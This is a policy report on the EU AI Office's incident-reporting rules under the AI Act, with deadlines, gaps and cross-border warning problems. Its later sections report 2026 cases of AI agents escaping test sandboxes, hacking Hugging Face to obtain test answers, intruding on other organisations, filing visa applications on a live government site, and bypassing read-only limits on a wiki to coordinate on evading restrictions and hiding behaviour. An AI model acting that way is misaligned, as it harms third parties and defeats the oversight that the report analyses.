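# The EU AI Office and other regional regulators in global AI incident notification

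## The EU AI Office and the need to warn other countries

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding agents. Its authority comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, a company with one of the most capable models on the EU market must tell the Office when that model causes a serious incident. Few public authorities have a legal right to such reports, and the rest depend on the press and on what companies choose to tell them.

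The AI Office is a group of units inside the European Commission and has no legal standing of its own, so a letter from the Office to a foreign ministry would be a letter from the Commission. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put it in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the department that also deals with telecoms and online platforms.

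The same decision tasks the Office with developing methods for testing models, watching for unforeseen risks, investigating possible breaches of the rules and contributing to the Commission's cooperation with non-member states, which EU law calls "third countries". Article 7's examples of that cooperation are promoting the EU's approach to AI, contributing to international work on regulation and helping to carry out international agreements. Warning a government about a specific incident is not among the examples, but the words "in particular" before them leave the list open. The decision also leaves foreign and security policy to the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which could complicate any warning that involves military or intelligence matters. The Office has an adviser for international affairs, and *European AI Office*, the Commission's public description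 of the body, lists collaboration with "similar institutions worldwide" among its tasks.

### Which models and which companies

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission gives large generative models as the typical example.

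Only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must report incidents to the Office. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, and a model has systemic risk if the Act treats it as able to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this class because it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant harms, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss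 of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions on their own. The Commission thinks the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to them.

Only the Commission, through the Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office also oversees an AI system when the same company or group built both the system and the model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems. So the Office oversees OpenAI's own chatbot, while an authority in a bank's country would normally oversee that bank's chatbot, even if it runs on an OpenAI model. The European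 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the Office inspect the business premises of the companies whose systems it oversees, but only inside the Union.

That limit matters because most of the important companies are outside the EU. Article 2 of the Act, shown in its amended form in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In practice these are mainly American firms, followed by Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from late July 2026, concluded that the Act "will overwhelmingly police non-European companies"; France's Mistral competes, but is not among the leaders. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who follows the law for the European Parliament, said the gap exists because Europe has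 not found the money to finance its own alternatives. In August 2026 the Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The EU AI Office is an unusual regional regulator because its legal reach stops at the EU's border, while the engineers and servers behind a typical incident are outside the EU.

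### The calendar

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began a full year before anyone could enforce them.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | The decision that creates the AI Office takes effect |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, including incident reports for models with systemic risk |
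| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amends the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The Act reaches models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, a provider that failed to report an incident broke the law, but the Commission could not compel answers or impose fines. Now it can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It began using these powers fairly quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests, which are formal demands for documents or answers, to 24 August 2026. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's article about the requests appeared on the 26th.) Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties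 that include incident reporting.

The July 2026 amendments, which many summaries describe as a postponement of the AI Act, delayed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* pointed out at the time that they neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. One gap remains, because models released before August 2025 are exempt from the duty to report until August 2027. The gap is closing as leading companies replace their models, though an older model whose parameters anyone can download may stay in use for years.

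### Reports, alerts and disclosures

People say that a company "reported an incident" when they mean any of three quite different acts, and the difference decides who knows what.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Serious incidents are those that lead to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must cover the relevant facts and any possible corrective measures. Providers that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 also accept fixed deadlines, as short as two days for some incidents according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview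 of the Code of Practice* (2025). The reports are not public by default, because Article 55 places whatever the provider hands over, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78.

An alert is a warning that one authority sends to another so that the recipient can act. Article 55 does not instruct the Office to send alerts outside the EU, and it names no foreign authority as a recipient of the provider's own report. EU texts also use "alert" for a warning to the Office from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement.

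A public announcement of an AI incident is not addressed to any particular regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, objected that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office may still have received a confidential report, which need not have reached a member of Parliament. But the announcement evidently left the Commission with questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from December 2026, cites unnamed people who said that in October, about three months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more detail on their incidents and whether these had affected organisations in the EU.

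Governments may still need alerts even when companies publish a great deal. A public post reaches a ministry in Brasília at the same time as anyone who wants to repeat the attack, so until the weakness is fixed, the company and any regulator that holds the useful details have good reason not to publish them. An alert can give those details to only the few people who need them. It can also go out before the company has decided what to announce, or when it would prefer to announce nothing.

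Besides reports, the Office receives information through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of models and systems. It promises to treat this information as confidential. As with a provider's report, this raises the question of who else may see it.

### Why an incident in Brussels matters in Canberra or Brasília

A provider generally trains one model and sells access to it in many countries. Suppose someone finds a way to make such a model give effective help with an attack on water utilities, the first victim is in Portugal, and the provider reports the incident to the AI Office. Someone in Australia or Brazil could use the same method on the same model that day. The Australian and Brazilian governments would want to know which model is involved, roughly what it did, and whether a fix exists, but they would not need the whole file.

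The Commission's remedies may also fail to protect people outside the EU. Its enforcement powers extend to recalling a model, but a recall under the AI Act applies to the EU market. Customers elsewhere would keep using the model unless the provider or their own government intervened, and a government can hardly act on a problem it has not heard of. A recall is even less effective for a model with open weights, whose parameters the provider has published for download, because copies are already on machines all over the world. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released one of the largest such models, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

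Australia now has a concrete interest in being warned. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian report published by Punto Informatico in October 2026, lists Australian sites, along with European and American ones, among the targets of that year's runaway agents.

A provider could tell Australia itself, and some will. But the AI Act doesn't require it to, and a cautious provider has reason not to, since each additional recipient could leak the information or open an investigation. Providers have not been consistently open even with the EU, which can impose heavy fines. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* notes that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Yet according to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to the same model. A middle-sized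 country with no comparable law has less to bargain with, so it would probably be told later or told less.

The AI Office will not know about every incident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that it does once the escaped model affects the EU market. Even on that generous reading, the Office might have nothing to pass on about an escape that harmed only Australian targets.

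No global body fills the gap. As of December 2026, none appears to receive AI incident reports that companies must send by law. A negative like this is hard to prove, but the likeliest candidates all fall short:

- The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies, runs an incident monitor that works from news articles. Its entry *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026), dated 25 August, classes the subject as a "hazard" and not an "incident", because the underlying article mentioned only warnings. By then OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack a month earlier. The label describes the article, and an event that no journalist has heard of gets no label.
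- The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testing bodies, features in the Code of Practice as a source of guidance on risks. The Code does not make it a recipient of incident reports.
- The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promoted and 29 countries joined in July 2026, was "notably light on specifics", in The Next Web's words, and no reporting duty is known to come with it.

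That leaves authorities like the AI Office, each of which acts as an intake point, receiving incident reports first under its own law. Some US states have also written reporting duties into law. Can a regional intake point lawfully warn countries outside its region when it received the information under a promise of secrecy? And if several intake points exist side by side, with different triggers, deadlines and secrecy rules, does the rest of the world get warnings sooner, or does each intake point hold information that the others never see?

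## What providers must report, and when

The Act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice sets a deadline of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. How soon the AI Office learns of an incident therefore depends partly on whether the company signed the Code, and a country that relies on the Office for a warning will learn of it later than the Office does.

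### The duty in the Act

Article 55(1)(c) contains the reporting duty but, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of 30 July 2026, does not explain when it is "appropriate" for a provider to report to a national authority as well as to the AI Office. The European Union's July 2026 amending regulation did not change this wording or the definition of a serious incident.

The article also requires providers to track and document incidents, and that work has to start before anything goes wrong. A recital in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) explains that by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information is often scattered, and some of it may be gone. In the same recital, signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make it easier for a company's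 lawyers to approve an early one.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption in the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

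The definition concerns AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. The word "indirectly" is an important link between them. If a hospital's software runs on a provider's model and a patient dies because of a bad output, the provider has an incident to report, even though another company built the software and the provider may never have seen it.

"Irreversible" is the hardest word in the list to interpret, and Article 3 does not define it. Engineers usually end a blackout within hours, so a provider could argue that even a very serious one was reversible. A regulator could answer that some of the damage, such as spoiled medicines and ruined furnaces, was not. A blackout judged reversible might still count as serious harm to health or property, but signatories of the Code would then have fifteen days to report it instead of two.

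The definition also does not limit the harm to the EU, except that the line on fundamental rights concerns EU law. Read literally, it makes a death in Brazil a serious incident if a system running on one of these models led to it. A provider could object that the Act regulates the EU market and that Article 55 refers elsewhere to risks "at Union level". Both readings seem somewhat defensible. Under the broader reading, providers would have to tell the AI Office about harm in countries whose own governments have no right to a report, which would make the Office much more useful to those governments.

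### How signatories find out

Harm often happens far from the provider, so Commitment 9 of the Code, which covers incident reporting, begins with detection. Under Measure 9.1, signatories consider the Code's methods for monitoring a model after release. They also look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They tell customers, users and companies that modify the model or build products on it how to report an incident to the signatory or, where direct channels exist, to the authorities.

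A direct channel lets the Office check on the provider. If a customer reports an incident and the provider doesn't, the Office can ask the provider why.

This kind of detection works best for models that the provider runs on its own servers. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork unless the model has systemic risk, so a company that publishes such a model's weights has the same duty to report as OpenAI. But the company can't see what people do with the copies, so it may learn of incidents mainly from press reports and social media, where foreign governments can find them too.

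The Code does not require signatories to report a near miss, which its glossary defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Office can still learn of near misses indirectly. A report on an actual incident must include connected patterns, such as data on earlier near misses. A signatory may also have to revise its Model Report, the safety file it gives the Office for each model, if a near miss undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It only has to finish the revision within "a reasonable amount of time", and must then send it to the Office within five business days of internal sign-off. This is unfortunate for global alerting, because near misses give warning before anyone is hurt.

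### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items. Seven belong in the first report:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- a description of the available material on the model's part in it
- what the provider has done or intends to do
- what the provider recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do

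The other two, the connected patterns already mentioned and a root cause analysis, can follow later. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

Signatories provide this information "to the best of their knowledge" and note in the report anything they don't yet know. Reports on more serious incidents need more detail. In November 2025 the Commission published a template to make the format of companies' reports consistent.

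The split between early and late items is awkward for a government outside the EU. Someone defending a power grid in São Paulo would most like to know which inputs triggered the model's behavior and which safeguard failed. Those details are in the root cause analysis, which the provider may not send for months. The first report names the model and describes the chain of events, which is probably enough for a basic warning.

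None of the nine items covers where else the same thing could happen, so a provider can submit a complete report without naming any other country where it sells the model. Other countries would most naturally come up in the provider's recommendations to the authorities. For example, a company that knew of exposed customers in Brazil could recommend that the Office warn the Brazilian government, but it is not required to.

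Commitment 9 does not address other countries, but the chairs and vice-chairs did in a statement on publication day. They expected the Office to receive "unique information" from providers and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions, with due regard for trade secrets and security risks. The statement is included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

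The Code lets signatories redact a Model Report when national security laws that bind them require it, but they may redact an incident report only when other EU law makes it necessary. If the US government ordered an American provider to keep part of an incident secret, the provider could not obey the order and also meet the letter of its commitment. It would probably obey the order, and the Office might not learn that anything was missing.

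### The deadlines

The time limit for the first report depends on the harm. In three of the four rows below, the Code sets the same limits as Article 73 of the Act, the separate rule for high-risk AI systems.

| What the model's involvement led to | Code of Practice: first report to the AI Office | Article 73: report to a national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
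| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days (2 if the infringement is widespread) |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not from the incident itself. A reasonably likely suspicion is enough to trigger the duty. If a substation fails in January and the provider first connects the failure to its model in March, the two days run from March. A company could delay the deadline by not looking, but it would be breaking its commitment to look.

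These are presumably calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. An exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not explain, could excuse a late report.

The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but such breaches are not among the four harms in the Act. If thieves copy a model's weights and have not yet used them, nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed, and it's debatable whether the copying harms property. A signatory could argue that the theft is not a serious incident, since under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. On this view, the five-day limit only speeds up reports on breaches that also caused one of the four harms.

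The argument against the narrow reading is that the Code explicitly lists the escape of weights, and signatories agreed to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It would be strange to list stolen weights and then exclude nearly every theft of them. The broader reading seems closer to what the drafters wanted, but the narrow one is easier to defend from the text. The ambiguity is also a problem for other governments, since stolen weights can turn up in any country.

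After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The update corrects the first report and adds any of the remaining items that are available. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider may combine them in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

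The Code's glossary defines an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. In practice, the provider is the first to judge whether this has happened. The Code sets no time limit for resolving an incident, so if that takes a year, the final report could come fourteen months after the event, following about a dozen updates.

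Signatories keep their incident records for at least five years, so an authority that learns of an event in 2030 could still ask about a related incident from 2027.

### Signatories, other providers and fines

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

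Providers that did not sign the Code of Practice still have to report under Article 55, but they are not bound by the Code's timetable. Article 55(2) requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A company could propose its own deadlines, but it would struggle to justify taking a month to report a disabled power station when legislators chose two days in Article 73.

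Until July 2026 the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have extended the deadlines to companies like Meta. The European Union's amending regulation removed that power. According to the accompanying recital, codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission can still write its own common rules, but only if it finds the Code inadequate.

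Missing a deadline in the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, even for a signatory. If OpenAI reported a disrupted power station on day four, it would have broken its commitment, but the Commission would have to show that four days amounted to undue delay before it could fine the company. The Commission would have a good argument, since OpenAI had accepted that two days was feasible.

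The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The limit is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and a flat €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For AI systems that the Office supervises directly, the 2026 amendments added daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which can force a company to answer a formal demand for information.

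Large fines could also make companies more cautious about what they put in writing. A report filed on day two contains guesses, and a lawyer may prefer to wait for facts. The recital about wrongdoing helps a little, but it does not protect a company whose report reveals another breach.

Nobody knows how many companies will be reporting in a few years. The chairs wrote in their statement that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to narrow the group. If the Commission does not, the Office will receive many more reports, a growing share of them from companies well behind the leaders.

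### High-risk systems

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of an electricity supply. They report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened, and that authority must notify the Commission immediately.

Article 73 is stricter than the rules for models in some respects. It gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures, while Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to act. Providers of high-risk systems also may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until they have told the authorities. The incident rules for models have no such restriction, so a provider can patch its model immediately, which protects users everywhere but may destroy evidence.

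Providers have nothing to report under Article 73 yet, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The amending regulation did not change Article 73's date, but it delayed those rules until December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Once those rules apply, reports about high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises directly will go to the Office. It must then promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and the harm occurred in Poland, the Office must send the information to Ireland.

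### A worked example: the power operator

At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, an American provider that has signed the Code learns that an agent running on its model has destroyed control equipment at a power operator in a member state. The operator cannot repair the equipment, so the disruption is irreversible as well as serious. Power operators in Brazil use the same agent with the same settings and have the same weakness.

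| Date in 2027 | What happens under the Code |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | The provider learns that its model was involved, and the clock starts |
| Wednesday 3 March | The first report is due at the AI Office |
| Wednesday 31 March | An update is due, four weeks after the first report |
| Thursday 15 April | The provider resolves the incident |
| Monday 14 June | The final report is due, 60 days after resolution |

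The time of day does not affect these dates because the Code counts in days, but it would under laws elsewhere that count in hours. If the provider had filed on 2 March, the first update would have been due on 30 March. A second update would have been due on 28 April, but the provider resolved the incident before then.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and the AI Office can address that representative instead of the provider. The Office can therefore start asking questions on 3 March without waiting for business hours in California.

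The member state's authorities may not receive their own report. The rules on high-risk systems will not yet apply in March 2027, so Article 73 will not require one, and Article 55 requires the provider to inform a national authority only "as appropriate". It would be odd not to inform one when a power operator has lost its equipment. If the same thing happened in 2028, and the agent counted as a high-risk system by then, its provider would have to send the national authority a separate report within two days.

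On 3 March the Office will know the model, the victim, the chain of events and the provider's first response. It might learn the exact cause on 31 March. If the analysis takes longer, the Code lets the provider wait until 14 June, 105 days after it learned of the incident, to submit the full version.

Brazil does not appear in this timetable and may not appear in the provider's report. Since the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, the provider could also treat the incident as resolved while Brazilian operators were still exposed. Brazilian customers will probably get the fix at the same time as everyone else if the provider changes the model on its own servers, but if each operator has to change a new setting by hand, someone has to tell the Brazilian operators to do so.

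## The first reports of 2026 and the limits of the duty

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about three incidents in which their AI agents had interfered with other people's computer systems. No one died and no power station failed in these incidents, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required the companies to report them. The answer affects which future incidents the AI Office will learn about.

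### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safety filters switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the models in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face probably hosted the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials.

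Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had informed law enforcement, but it could not say whose agent it was or which model was behind it. OpenAI has said it became aware of the problem only after this announcement. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

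The Commission heard shortly before the public did. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July, carried by The Indian Express) reports that both companies briefed the Commission and quotes an official saying they did so "bilaterally before they become public". The attack on Hugging Face had been public since 16 July, so the official presumably meant OpenAI's part in it. If so, OpenAI told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. It's unclear whether the briefing contained everything a first report needs. Benifei's complaint about the corporate blog was fair with regard to Parliament, but the Commission already knew.

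### Anthropic's tests

On Thursday 30 July (Friday according to Fortune, 2026), Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report of July 2026.

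Anthropic appears to have made the discovery itself, since press reports mention no victim or researcher who alerted it first, but they don't give the date. The Commission official's remark also covers Anthropic, so the Commission knew by 30 July, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic took two days or two months to report.

The public can wait months to learn of an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later disclosure by Anthropic. In October, the company revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website after the practice form it should have filled in failed to load. The model filed the applications in May and August, so the first came about five months before the announcement. Anthropic told the US government about the episode, and officials processed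 none of the applications.

### The German wiki

Thousands of OpenAI agents turned DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for software developers, into a message board. The agents had permission only to read the site, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, but they got around the restriction. They left each other results, links and tips for their tasks. The researchers who found the messages said some tips were about bypassing restrictions and hiding behaviour. OpenAI disputes parts of their interpretation, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

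Accounts differ on the dates of the incident. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), which draws on the researchers' report, gives 11 May to 2 July. The Brussels Times puts it in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* puts it in the spring but also reports that the agents stayed for two months. The researchers' dates are the most exact, and the others are compatible with them if May was when the incident started.

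The counts don't match either. Infobae reports 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, while The Brussels Times and The Next Web report about 18,000 posts. The higher figure may include messages that the researchers could not attribute to a particular agent.

Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had pursued something their developers did not intend. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leadership had already known for weeks. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he would not say when.

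That date would show whether OpenAI was late. If "weeks" means at least two, OpenAI knew by 22 August. A report was then due by 27 August under the five-day limit, or by 6 September, the day before Regnier spoke, under the fifteen-day limit. It is unclear whether OpenAI met either deadline.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | From April | 11 May to 2 July |
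| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, the victim | Apparently Anthropic | Four outside researchers |
| When the company knew | 20 July | Before 30 July, exact date unknown | Weeks before 5 September |
| When the Commission knew | 20 or 21 July | By 30 July | By 7 September, exact date undisclosed |
| When the public knew | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 30 July | 4 September |

### Models that nobody has released

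Article 55 applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model it had never released.

A company could cite two passages of the Act to argue that the law does not cover such a model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in inno3's *Open source and AI*, also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. On this argument, a company that is still testing a model has no incident to report, whatever the model does. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank CEP, likewise links the reporting duty to market access. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption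 excludes testing from the Act.

But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) pointed out, and an agent that breaks into a working company is certainly operating outside the laboratory. OpenAI could reply that this exception applies to trials a company plans to run in the real world, whereas it had planned a closed test and the containment failed. The exemption does not specifically address escapes, probably because its drafters did not have them in mind.

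The exemption may matter less in the actual cases than the argument suggests. OpenAI named two models in the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the reporting duty applied to it, whatever the status of the other model. OpenAI might answer that the tested version had reduced safeguards and was not the one it sold. Anthropic is in a similar position, since Anadolu Agency listed Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A company whose incident involved only an unreleased model would have a much better case for the exemption.

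The Commission has given two answers on whether the Act covers internal testing, and they don't quite agree. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. In October a Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act covers escaped models once they affect the EU market, but that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing.

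The October answer is easier to defend in public but awkward in practice. If the Act starts to apply to an unreleased model only when it escapes, the provider has no duty under the Act to monitor the model beforehand, when monitoring could have prevented the escape or caught it early. Under the September answer, the duties would apply as soon as a company started using the model internally. That avoids the problem, but it would also turn a lot of ordinary research into regulated activity, which Article 2(8) was supposed to prevent.

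Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be sufficient for these models, but that Parliament and governments would have to update it if the exemption turned out to be as broad as some lawyers claim. In his view the risk begins when the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that get loose. That is a sensible account of what the law should do, but a judge would have to reconcile it with a text that excludes research models in two places.

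Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that incidents with unreleased models may become more common, and that a reporting duty that begins at the product launch would miss them. The models that developers use internally will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and developers may run them with fewer safeguards, especially when measuring the limits of what a model can do. If AI also speeds up the developers' own research, the gap between internal and public models could grow.

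### Intrusions without proven harm

Even if the Act covers an escaped model, the incident must lead to one of the four harms in Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) warned that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. HSF Kramer wrote in late July that the legal status of the attack on Hugging Face would depend on its consequences, which the two companies were still investigating.

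Hugging Face had to close the weakness, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. Calling that serious harm to property would be a stretch. Arnold and Llerena describe the attack as causing "limited monetary harm and no physical injury", and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Personal data might offer a better argument, because the definition includes breaches of law that protects fundamental rights, and EU data protection law does so. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it was still checking whether the agents had reached data about customers or partners. Even a confirmed leak might not be enough, because it would not prove that anyone violated data protection law. The argument would also not help with many other cases, since most of the reported attacks by runaway agents exposed no personal data, according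 to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in their Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They also suggest that OpenAI's disclosure to European regulators was perhaps more important than its disclosure to the public.

Fischer and Presta link to the same article when they write that the definition "arguably wouldn't cover" the attack on Hugging Face, since it caused none of the four harms. That may be a reasonable reading of Article 3(49), but it differs from the position in Bastians and Herbosch's subtitle. Their doubt is about the next incident, so citing them as saying that OpenAI had nothing to report reverses their position.

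The wiki incident is the kind of case that could fall outside the reporting duty. A model behaved in a way its developer did not intend, on a site whose owner had not agreed to it, but The Next Web observed that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Unwanted posts on a dormant website would count as serious harm only under a very broad reading of "property".

The wiki also doesn't fit the usual picture of an incident as one failure with one effect. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes a single event. One of its examples was the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and stock prices briefly collapsed. The criticism was about high-risk systems,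 but Article 55 relies on the same definition of a serious incident. None of the thousands of edits to DseWiki would be worth reporting on its own, but it was alarming that the agents were helping each other.

### The Commission's guidance

The Commission has tried to settle part of the dispute in its guidelines on general-purpose models, where, as Fischer and Presta note, it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. On that reading, the attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's three victims were reportable even without further harm. The wiki case is less certain, because it's debatable whether the agents committed a serious cybersecurity breach by writing where they had no permission.

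The guidelines are not binding. The Commission can use them to explain how it understands the four harms, but it can't add a fifth, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what Article 3(49) means. If the Commission fined a company for failing to report an intrusion, the company would have a reasonable chance of winning in court by arguing that nobody had suffered any of the four harms.

Still, the guidelines have some practical weight, because they tell companies what the regulator expects and that regulator can now fine them. A company that doesn't report because it reads the duty more narrowly than the guidelines do risks a fine. Reporting carries little legal risk, since the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company can therefore file a report and still maintain that it had no duty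 to.

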